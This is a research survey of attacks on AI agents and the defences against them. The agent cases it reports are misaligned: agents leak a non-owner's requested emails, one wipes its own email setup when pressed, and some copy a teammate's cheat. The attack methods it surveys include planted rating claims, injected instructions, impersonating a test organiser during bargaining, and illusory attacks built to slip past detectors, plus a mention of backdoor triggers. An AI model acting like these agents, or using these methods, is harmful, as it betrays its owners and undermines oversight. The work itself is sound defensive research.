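*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl has a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles has 3.9. The owner of Attacker Noodles can edit the tags on its listing, and adds a claim that the platform has updated its rating to 4.9. The agent believes the claim and orders there. A reviewer who checks the order against the request finds nothing wrong, because the agent appears to have chosen the highest-rated restaurant.

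PIPES checks information before the agent sees it. Each field in a tool's response has a description of who controls it and what it may contain. Merchants control the tags, which may describe the food but may not state the platform's ratings. A language model compares the tag with this description and with the numerical rating. It finds that the tag goes beyond what the description allows, so PIPES deletes the tag. The agent then sees the ratings, 4.5 and 3.9, and orders from Honest Bowl.

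Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so PIPES filters them based on why the agent opened them. If the agent opened the inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, PIPES removes emails that don't fit that purpose.

Kariyappa and colleagues gave an attacking model ten tries per case and let it see the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The table shows results for agents running Gemma 4, averaged over three areas in each benchmark. VitaBench covers deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings, and AgentDyn covers shopping, GitHub work and daily life. The task performance figures come from runs without attacks.

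| Defence | VitaBench: attacks that succeeded | VitaBench: task performance | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| Model that reviews each proposed action | 38.6% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor, which deletes injected instructions | 19.1% | 85.8% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| DRIFT, which deletes instructions and checks actions against a plan | 17.9% | 84.4% | 5.0% | 81.7% |
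| PIPES | 2.8% | 85.0% | 1.7% | 100.0% |

Reviewing actions worked well on AgentDyn, though it considerably reduced the number of completed tasks. It worked much less well on VitaBench. Over both benchmarks, PIPES reduced attack success from 84.7% to 2.3% for Gemma 4 and from 21.6% to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, without lowering average task performance. The attacker controlled only one field or document at a time, and Kariyappa and colleagues prepared the field descriptions themselves. A company adopting PIPES would need accurate descriptions for all its tools.

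Most of the other mechanisms do little to prevent the noodle order. Role permissions allow it because ordering food is the agent's job. Signatures would correctly confirm that the listing came from the platform. ScopeGate could cap the price and exclude unknown payees, but both restaurants are legitimate payees. AgentArmor could trace the choice to text that a merchant wrote, but every order depends partly on such text, so a rule against using it would block every order.

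Corroboration helps when an independent source exists, such as a rating from another platform, but neither corroboration nor PIPES can verify a claim that only the merchant can make. If Attacker Noodles describes a very spicy dish as mild, PIPES lets the false description through because it belongs in that field. An attacker may not need to lie. If a seller really cuts a price for an hour, the information is accurate and comes from the proper source, so these checks would not reject it.

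## How much harm ordinary actions can do

An attacker limited to the actions open to any participant seems weak compared with one who can rewrite the victim's observations. Standen and colleagues agree, rating action in the shared environment as the most feasible way to attack a victim, but also the most difficult and the least effective. The attacker has to find a situation that can really arise and that the victim's training did not prepare it for, and better training leaves fewer of these situations.

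An attack that takes a long time to find can still work almost every time. The survey cites only six papers that used this approach, and describes one of the attacks, on the strategy game StarCraft II, as highly effective.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked robots in a physics simulator. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In another, a robot takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper. Two more are wrestling matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". Each robot observes the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

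The victims were strong players for their time. Another team had trained them for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps through *self-play*, in which a policy improves by playing against earlier versions of its opponent. The attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as any victim.

A normal blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. Neither the adversarial blocker nor the adversarial goalkeeper stood up. The blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

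In humanoid wrestling, a robot loses as soon as it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normally trained opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues tested an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all, to see whether any strange behaviour would confuse these victims. Both opponents won less than 1% of games against the runner and in the wrestling matches. They won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, but a goalkeeper also wins when the kicker misses. Most victims could therefore cope with odd opponents, and the attacker had to find particular positions that they couldn't cope with.

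Recordings of activity inside the victims' neural networks support this. The activity was least typical against the adversarial opponent, but only slightly more typical against the random one. Since the random opponent hardly ever won outside the penalty shootout, unusual inputs alone cannot explain the adversarial opponent's success.

### What the blinding test separates

A blocker can stop a runner by getting in its way, or by making it react badly to what it sees. Videos of a falling runner don't always show which happened. Gleave and colleagues separated the two effects by blinding the runner to the blocker's position. They replaced that reading with a fixed value typical of the start of a game and left everything else unchanged, so the blocker followed the same policy and could still collide with the runner.

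| Blocker | Games won against the normal runner | Games won against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The normal blocker did better against a runner that couldn't see it, as expected of an opponent that physically gets in the way. The adversarial blocker lost almost every game against the blinded runner. Blinding the runner would not have helped if this blocker won by obstruction, so nearly all its victories against a runner that could see must have depended on the runner seeing it.

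Those observations were accurate, because the blocker was lying on the ground in that position, but the runner's policy responded to them badly.

An ideal decision-maker never does worse on average with more information, since it can ignore whatever isn't useful. The runner's policy fell far short of this ideal. But permanently blinding the runner would be a poor defence, because it would then lose most of its games against normal blockers.

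Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker. That blocker's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal one. They trained another runner against both blockers, choosing one at random for each game. This runner kept more of its ability, although the normal blocker won 57% of games instead of 48%.

They then repeated the attack on both retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the original attacker had, and they could also beat the original runner. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The extra training seems to have made the runners harder to confuse, so the attackers had to rely on physical contact.

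### An attack through a position on a map

Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the numbers they observe. A humanoid wrestler's joint positions make up 24 of its opponent's inputs, while those of an ant, a four-legged robot, make up 15. The attack worked much less well on the ants. This may partly be because four-legged robots are harder to topple, but the result raised the possibility that agents with simple, accurate inputs would be safe.

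*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) tests such an agent. A robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road. Neither may cross the road, so the human cannot touch the robot or block its path. The robot observes the exact positions of both agents, the boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent is holding. It earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for placing it on the cart, and loses 0.005 for each step, so the maximum score is just under 6.

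Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human who moved at random, and all five scored close to the maximum. They then trained three adversarial humans against each robot, for as many steps as the robot had trained. The most harmful adversary reduced a robot's average score by 126%, to below zero. Typically, the human loitered near a corner of the map and the robot stopped moving. In one game, the robot froze on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

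The attacks also worked on robots that the attacker had not trained against. One robot's score fell by 6.05 points when it met a human trained against another robot. Some of these attacks did more damage than those developed for the targeted robot, so an attacker may not need access to its intended victim.

The human's position is irrelevant to the robot's task, so the robot could have learned to ignore it. Lim and Soh found that the network's first layer still gave weight to the human's coordinates. During training, the random human had mostly stayed in one part of its area, so the robot had rarely encountered a human in the corners.

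When Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, and so covered more of the map, the attacks no longer had a visible effect. This supports Standen and colleagues' point that better training can remove openings for an attacker. However, a small map is easy to cover, and Lim and Soh doubt that training could cover every situation in a more complex environment.

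Preparing for falsified inputs may not help either. Peng and colleagues tested CAMP, the training method that improves guarantees against altered observations, on victims facing the hostile bystanders, and it had no effect on the attack.

### A superhuman Go program

The victims so far were simulated robots of modest ability, and a slight change in movement can be enough to make such a robot fall. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose a much harder target, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it.

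The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Both sides see the whole board, so the attacker could not hide anything or falsify KataGo's input. Its one advantage in knowledge was that it could run copies of KataGo's neural network on any position, though it couldn't inspect the numbers inside the network. Anyone can run such copies, because KataGo is free to download.

This attacker learned by playing against a frozen KataGo, rather than against itself as Go programs usually do. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started to win.

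The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained another attacker against the repaired program. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

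Searching ahead gave KataGo some protection. Each position it examines while choosing a move counts as a *visit*. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays much better than the best humans, but the attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The attacker won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The attacker beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, although KataGo can beat professionals and the attacker loses even to amateurs. A ranking of players by general ability would therefore have given no warning of the attack.

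Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

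These results support Standen and colleagues' claim that such attacks are difficult. Finding the ring attack took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or about six years on one graphics processor. Simple handwritten attacks mostly failed. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang, Gleave and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. But the difficulty lay in finding the attack, and once it was found, a skilled player could learn it from game records.

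The results count against the survey on effectiveness. Acting in the environment may still rank last among the five routes, since none of these experiments compared them on the same victim. An attacker who could falsify KataGo's view of the board, for example, would presumably win every game. But legal moves alone won 97% of games, so a low ranking is a poor guide to how much harm an attack can do.

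### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

An attacker's ordinary action against a language-model agent is usually to send or post text. The text can contain hidden instructions, false claims, requests for things the sender has no right to, or an honest offer. A filter that looks for hidden instructions may miss the other kinds.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured how well automated attacks with hidden instructions work. The attacker could write one item that an agent would read during its task, such as the body of an email. The study tested 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

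Another language model wrote the hostile text and revised it after seeing how the agent reacted. This method succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but about 5% against GPT-5. Attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker had to develop them on GPT-5 itself.

Protection thus depends heavily on the model. Even 5% may be too high for an agent that handles money or private data, since an attacker can easily send many emails.

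### False claims in a marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers compared hidden instructions with ordinary dishonesty in a simulated market. Buying agents looked for restaurants or building contractors for customers. They could search, exchange messages with sellers' agents, receive offers and pay. A dishonest seller could change only the description of its own business.

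Some of these descriptions contained invented awards, made-up customer reviews, or false warnings that nearby competitors were unsafe, all of which might also deceive people. Others contained instructions to the buyer's agent about which business to choose.

Hidden instructions often led the weaker models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B) to send every payment to the dishonest seller. Fake awards and reviews also won that seller more business from these models, especially GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

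Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the attempts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. The main exception was a set of instructions disguised as an emergency warning. When a dishonest restaurant used these instructions, it received an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments from Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with less than 1 in most other tests.

All these models are now old, and the attacks were fixed texts. A seller who could watch the results and revise its description might do better. The test also covers only crude claims, such as fake awards. An agent that resists those might still miss a believable lie about a dish or a delivery time.

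### Bargaining for profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, let the attacker adapt. The attacker is simply the other party in a negotiation, and its only aim is to make money. As in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the victim stays fixed and the attacker learns only from results. A program rewrites the attacker's prompt, has each version negotiate with the victim, and keeps the versions that earn the most. The program isn't told which tactics count as attacks.

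In one of their four games, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 points. If they reach a deal, each player's profit is their share minus a cost of 30. An even split gives each a profit of 20, and any deal gives them a combined profit of 40. If they don't agree, both get zero, so a player should never accept less than 30 points.

The table shows average profits over 20 games with each model. GPT-5.2 played the attacker throughout.

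| Victim | Attacker's profit before the search | Attacker's profit after the search | Victim's profit after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the attacker took about half the profit, so a tester would have had little reason to worry. Afterwards, every victim lost money on average, although each could have avoided any loss by refusing.

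GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other models but accepted very bad terms when it did agree. The two profits in its row add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that the players reached a deal in about 13 of the 20 games. GPT-5.2 must have lost about 20 points per deal on average, though it looks only slightly vulnerable when judged by the attacker's profit alone.

The attacker also gained in the other three games. In an auction where the item was worth 30 to both bidders, for example, it sometimes won with a bid below 5.

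Wang, Politi and colleagues report that the attacker relied mainly on negotiating tactics, such as urgency and invented constraints, and seldom on hidden instructions. Their examples make the boundary between the two less clear. In one, the attacker misstated how the game calculated profit. In others, it posed as the organiser of the test and announced false rules. A claim to be in charge is much like an injected instruction, even when made during a negotiation. A stricter test would allow hard bargaining and lies about one's own position, but bar the attacker from impersonating anyone else.

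Most of these attacks succeeded because the victim believed what the other player said about how the game worked. Wang, Politi and colleagues asked each victim model to summarise its worst games as a short list of rules, then added the list to its prompt. Against the same attacker, all six models then made a profit, ranging from 1.6 points for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.3 for GPT-5.2. Even the highest profit was less than half of an even share.

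The bargaining results are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 5% rate for hidden instructions. A negotiator has to read and answer the other side's messages, whereas an agent summarising an inbox can ignore commands in an email. A hidden instruction can also make an agent leak data or delete files, while a bad deal costs money.

### Requests from people without authority

Some attackers simply ask an agent to do what they want. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and they talked to people through the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also message it.

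One researcher, who didn't own the agent, told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails in a particular format. The agent returned details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When asked for more, it gave the full text of nine of them.

The wording of a request could matter more than what it would reveal. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number, bank details and medical information included. The researchers had planted this information, which belonged to a fictional person.

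In a third case, a researcher told an agent a secret by email and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, and the researcher agreed. The agent wiped its email setup and could no longer read its owner's mail, but the secret was still on the email provider's server.

Some attempts failed. Agents recognised that instructions broadcast to them violated their rules, refused to help forge an email, and rejected an attempt at manipulation. The messages they rejected were openly suspicious, while other agents complied with requests that looked routine.

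Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. The agent software was at an early stage, and the agents had no restrictions on the tools they could use. A rule that only the owner may read the mailbox would have stopped both leaks, however politely or urgently anyone asked. The failures are therefore better evidence about agents with broad powers and few controls than about agents under stricter limits.

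### Harm without any deception

An ordinary participant can also gain an unfair advantage by replying first, without lying or giving instructions. Bansal and colleagues found that buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. The researchers report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was 4.5-fold in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. A business's position in the search results made little difference to the leading models.

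A seller can exploit this habit just by answering quickly. Its statements may all be true, and nothing in the conversation would look like an attack. The preference also probably costs customers money. When Bansal and colleagues gave buying agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that poor offers from unsuitable businesses arrived early and the agents accepted them, though longer conversations may also have confused the agents.

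An agent's peers can also do harm openly. In Vaid's programming experiments, agents copied a teammate's cheat after seeing it in a shared record, without anyone asking them to.

Whether a fast seller counts as an attacker depends on its knowledge and goals, but a bad choice harms the buyer equally either way. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them to the buyer together, in random order.

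## What attacker and victim can know

A buying agent rarely knows whether a seller is honest, and a dishonest seller rarely knows what else the buyer can see. It isn't clear which of them this lack of information hurts more.

### What a single offer tells the buyer

Take the buying agent that watches a board with one slot per seller. Suppose demand for the goods is high or low with equal probability, and the buyer cannot see which. An honest seller posts an offer with probability 0.8 when demand is high and 0.2 when it is low. Buying earns 1 if demand is high and loses 2 if it is low. If $b$ is the probability the buyer assigns to high demand, buying earns $b - 2(1-b)$ on average, so the buyer should buy only if $b$ is at least 2/3.

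One offer from a seller who is certainly honest gives a belief of 0.8, which is enough. But suppose the slot belongs with probability $q$ to an attacker who always posts. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{post}) = \frac{0.8(1-q)+q}{[0.8(1-q)+q]+[0.2(1-q)+q]} = \frac{0.8+0.2q}{1+q}.$$

At $q = 0.3$ the buyer's belief is 0.66, which is just too low to justify buying. The buyer should stop buying once $q$ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Above that threshold, a lone offer is useless even if it comes from an honest seller.

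A second offer changes this if it comes from a seller whom the buyer knows to be honest and who decides independently of the first, given demand. That offer multiplies the odds of high demand by four. The doubtful offer cannot lower the odds below even, because an attacker who always posts reveals nothing about demand. With both offers, the buyer's belief that demand is high is therefore at least 0.8 for every $q$.

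That guarantee depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker can see demand and posts only when it is low, its offers are actively misleading. The buyer's belief after a lone offer is then $0.8(1-q)$, and the buyer should refuse once $q$ exceeds 1/6. Even with the honest seller's offer beside it, the belief drops to 0.73 at $q = 0.5$ and is too low to justify buying once $q$ exceeds 7/12.

### An attacker with a limited view

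Most earlier studies of adversarial policies gave the attacker a complete view of the environment. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) limited that view. In its main test, a team of trained predators chases faster prey across a flat map with obstacles. The predators are the victims and follow a frozen policy, while the attacker controls the prey. Ma and colleagues hid each predator from the prey with a fixed probability, or hid all predators beyond a certain distance. In another environment, a forest concealed any agent inside it. The predators see the full state in the formal model, so the study covers only limits on the attacker's view.

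With such incomplete observations, training may never converge, or may converge on a poor policy. SUB-PLAY splits the problem into *subgames* according to how many predators a prey can see. With three predators there are four subgames, because a prey can see zero, one, two or three of them. The attacker trains a separate policy for each subgame. During the attack, each prey counts the predators in view and switches to the matching policy.

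Some subgames seldom occur. In one setting, the prey saw all three predators 65% of the time and none of them only 4% of the time, which left little experience for training the policy for that second case. SUB-PLAY therefore copies experience between subgames, mostly from similar ones and mostly into those that have little of their own. In one test with two prey and three predators, splitting the game without copying experience made the attack weaker. The predators made a catch in 83% of games, compared with 78% against an ordinary adversarial policy. Copying experience lowered this to 62%, and keeping only the best version of each policy lowered it further to 58%.

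On average, the attack reduced the victims' performance to 52–59% of its normal level, depending on what limited the view. The normal level is their performance against simple prey that run in a straight line until they hit something.

The attack also worked when the prey couldn't see the predators. In one set of runs, the predators made a catch in 49% of games when the prey saw everything, 40% when each predator was invisible a quarter of the time, and 54% when the prey saw no predators. Ma and colleagues suggest that losing a little information helps because it simplifies the attacker's input.

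The trained prey mostly fled to the edges of the map at full speed, in different directions, which takes little information. They hadn't become better at escaping in general, since hand-written predators caught them slightly more often (31% of games) than they caught the simple prey (26%). Presumably the trained prey had learned the trained predators' habits during practice and so had less need to see those predators later.

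With the slower of two training algorithms, preparing the attack took 46 minutes on average, compared with 32 hours for training the victims. But the attacker needs a copy of the victim, or many chances to play against it. Ma and colleagues also let the victims switch among several policies. This made almost no difference if the attacker had practised against all of those policies. If it had practised against only a third of them, the attack became about 13% less effective on average over 30 settings, with results ranging from 43% less effective to 10% more effective.

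Input attackers can also do harm without seeing what they alter. Andam and colleagues describe one that adds prepared patterns to victims' observations that it cannot read.

### A defender who sees only alerts

A *one-sided partially observable stochastic game* (one-sided POSG) describes the opposite situation, in which the attacker sees the full state and the victim doesn't. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one to model the defence of a computer network. The state is the number of compromised servers. At each step, the attacker either tries to compromise another server or waits. The defender either restores all the servers, which interrupts service, or waits. The defender sees only alerts from an intrusion detection system, while the attacker sees the servers, the alerts and everything the defender has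 done.

Real attackers rarely know this much. Hammar and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that it fits many insiders, that defenders generally don't know what an attacker can see, and that it makes the game much easier to solve.

The defender keeps a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability that $s$ servers are compromised, and updates it after each new alert reading $o_t$:

$$b_t(s) \propto z(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} \sum_{a} \pi_A(a \mid b_{t-1}, s')\, b_{t-1}(s')\, f(s \mid s', a_D, a).$$

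Here $z$ is the probability of the alerts in state $s$, $f$ gives the chance of moving from $s'$ to $s$, $a_D$ and $a$ are the two sides' last actions, and $\pi_A$ is the attacker's strategy. The same alerts are more worrying if the attacker is aggressive than if it is patient, so the defender must assume something about the attacker's behavior to judge what has happened.

When there is a single server and alerts become more frequent after a break-in, both sides have simple best responses. The defender restores the server once its belief that a break-in has happened passes some threshold. Against such a defender, the attacker strikes only while that belief is below the attacker's own threshold. The attacker can work out the defender's belief because it sees the same alerts.

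Nobody can compute the equilibrium for realistic networks. The network in the study has 64 servers and 26,178 possible alert readings, and a standard solution method did not converge on it. McMahan and colleagues showed that optimal defence against false observations is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

### Beliefs about the attacker

A defender that cannot solve the game can still form a belief about what kind of attacker it faces. In *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (2022), Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues give each attacker a *type*, such as a state agency, a criminal or an insider. The type determines the attacker's behavior, much as a program would. The defender assigns a probability to each type, revises the probabilities as the game goes on, and picks the action with the best expected result across all types. A longer list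 of types allows more precise predictions but makes the calculation harder.

They also simulated a simpler game to measure how much knowledge helps the attacker. The attacker infects one machine after another, and the defender shuts the network down when the number of alerts, some of them false, reaches a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold and can see the count leaves just before the shutdown and keeps everything it has gained. An attacker who knows neither does very badly unless it can first practise against the defender, which again makes up for its poor view.

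A *Threatened Markov decision process* (Threatened MDP) needs no list of types. It adds the adversary's action $b$ to an ordinary MDP, and the agent estimates how often the adversary takes each action in each state. Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, do this by counting:

$$\hat\pi(b \mid s) = \frac{1 + C(s,b)}{\sum_{b'} \big(1 + C(s,b')\big)}.$$

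$C(s,b)$ is the number of times the adversary has chosen $b$ in state $s$. Suppose the adversary has four possible moves and went north 6 of the 10 times the agent saw it in this state. The agent then expects it to go north with probability 7/14, or 50%. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of $\sum_b \hat\pi(b \mid s)\, Q(s,a,b)$, where $Q(s,a,b)$ is the long-term reward it expects if it plays $a$ and the adversary plays $b$.

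Ružejnikov and Guy tested the method in a game on a seven-by-seven grid. Two players race for two coins, and a player wins by collecting both. Moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The table shows the results after 40,000 games, averaged over 1,000 runs. The hand-written opponent always heads for the nearest coin. The learning opponent uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and treats the other player as part of the environment.

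| What the agent knows at the start | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How moves work, and the opponent's policy | Hand-written | 18.5% | 11.5% | 70.0% |
| How moves work | Hand-written | 16.8% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Neither | Hand-written | 5.0% | 16.1% | 78.9% |
| How moves work | Learning | 40.6% | 1.4% | 58.0% |
| Neither | Learning | 26.9% | 4.1% | 69.0% |

Having to learn the opponent's policy lowered the agent's win rate by less than two percentage points, and having to learn how moves work as well lowered it by nearly twelve more. Not knowing how the environment worked was therefore the greater handicap, at least against an opponent whose policy never changed. The hand-written opponent also knew where the coins were, which the agent had to discover.

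The method assumes that the agent sees the adversary's action after every step. Ružejnikov and Guy acknowledge that attackers often hide their actions, and leave that case for later research. The agent's estimate also changes more slowly as it observes more actions, which a patient attacker could exploit. Suppose an agent sorts another's actions into harmless and hostile. After 1,000 harmless actions followed by 100 hostile ones, it would still put the chance of another hostile action at 101/1,102, or about 9%. Giving old observations less weight would help, but a brief lapse by an honest partner would then outweigh more of its good record.

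Language-model agents can build models of their opponents in words. In Cao and colleagues' system, the agent records what each of its opponent's moves seemed to depend on, keeps the explanations that recur, and uses them to predict the next move. In a game where players try to guess 80% of the group's average number, this method reduced GPT-4o's prediction error from 43% to 25%. Weaker models also improved when given the finished description of an opponent. Llama 3 8B won 31% of its games with it, compared with 7% using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These models are now old, and the opponents weren't trying to mislead the agent about their habits.

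### When the true explanation is missing

All these methods can go wrong if the agent never considers the true explanation. Hammar and colleagues study defenders whose *misspecified* model gives the truth a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule.

Their defender keeps a set of conjectures about the game, such as how often the attacker's attempts succeed. At each step it draws one conjecture according to its current beliefs, plans a few moves ahead as if that conjecture were true, acts, and updates its beliefs from the alerts that follow. Hammar and colleagues prove that if the game itself stays the same, the beliefs concentrate on the conjectures that fit the observations best. The measure of fit is the average of

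$$\ln \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{true model})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{conjecture})},$$

which is zero for a perfect match. In one simulation, the defender considered success rates between 0 and 80% when the attacker really succeeded every time. Its beliefs still narrowed to the best-fitting values on its list.

If both sides' strategies and conjectures stop changing, they have reached what economists call a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*. Each side does the best it can given its conjectures, and no other conjecture on its list would fit its observations better. Unlike players in an ordinary equilibrium, who are right about the game, both sides may be permanently wrong about it and never see evidence of their error. In the simulations, the defender did worse as the error in its conjecture grew.

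The simulated defender learned faster when it had fewer conjectures to consider. With two conjectures about how many moves ahead the attacker planned, it identified the right one after five steps. When the number of legitimate users kept changing, its beliefs about that number never settled. A short list of conjectures is therefore quicker to narrow down but may omit the correct one. The simulations assume that the attacker knows the defender's conjectures, which favours the attacker.

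### Attacks that look normal

A victim that cannot identify its attacker may still notice that something is wrong. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes detectors that learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it. One such detector, for robots that plan routes, extracts the main features of normal planning data and flags data that these features describe poorly.

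Attackers who expect a detector can try to look normal. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, made this a formal requirement for an input attacker. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over everything the victim observes and does when nobody attacks, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under attack $\nu$. The attacker looks for the $\nu$ that minimises the victim's reward, subject to

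$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily two distributions can be told apart using data. If it is zero, the distributions are identical, and no test based on the victim's own observations can do better than guessing.

A one-step example shows how an attacker can lie without changing how often the victim sees each state. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the right action depends on the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the victim's expected reward from 1 to 0. But the victim then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and it will notice after enough rounds. The attacker can avoid this by always lying in state 1 but lying only half the time in state 2. The victim then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as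 it would without an attack. The attacker still deceives the victim in two-thirds of rounds and reduces its expected reward to 1/6.

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks and tested them against a detector with a false alarm rate of 3%. The detector caught conventional attacks almost every time but illusory attacks very rarely. Conventional attacks did more damage when no detector was used, but illusory attacks did the most damage when the researchers assumed that detection stops an attack.

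They also showed ten people videos of two of the tasks. The participants readily identified conventional attacks as suspicious but were about as likely to accept an illusory attack as an undisturbed run. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

These attackers knew how the environment worked and could falsify observations by large amounts. A co-present attacker cannot choose the victim's observations as freely, but it can look normal too, as the seller board example shows. An honest seller posts half the time overall, because demand is high half the time. The table compares this seller with three attackers who hold the slot permanently. The buyer trusts the slot and buys whenever it shows an offer.

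| Who holds the slot | Share of rounds with an offer | Buyer's average result per round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest seller | 50% | +0.2 |
| Attacker who always posts | 100% | −0.5 |
| Attacker who posts at random half the time | 50% | −0.25 |
| Attacker who posts only when demand is low | 50% | −1 |

A monitor that counts offers would catch only the attacker who always posts. An attacker who can't see demand can escape this monitor by posting at random, but then does half as much harm as by always posting. An attacker who sees demand also escapes it, and does the most harm of the three.

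A monitor can still catch the attacking seller by using information the seller doesn't control. If the buyer later learns what demand was, it will find that this seller's offers always came at the wrong time. The monitor can also compare sellers, since two honest sellers post in the same round 34% of the time, but an honest seller and this attacker do so only 10% of the time. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that detectors need to improve and that developers should also secure the channels through which observations arrive. Securing the channel would stop the attacks they study, but not this seller's, because the board shows its offers correctly.

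An ordinary-looking action can also be a signal. An attacker who has tampered with a victim's training may have planted a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that begins when the victim sees a particular trigger. The trigger can be an opponent's move, and only the attacker knows which one. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors while an agent is running, covers these triggers as well as altered inputs.

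### The cost of suspicion

When attackers are rare, most alarms are false, so a victim who treats everyone as an attacker because some attacks look normal will usually be wrong. Suppose an attacker is active on a network 1% of the time and sets off an alert with probability 0.5 per step, while harmless activity does so with probability 0.1. The chance that an attacker is active, given an alert, is then only about 5%, so a defender who shut the network down at every alert would do so unnecessarily about 95% of the time.

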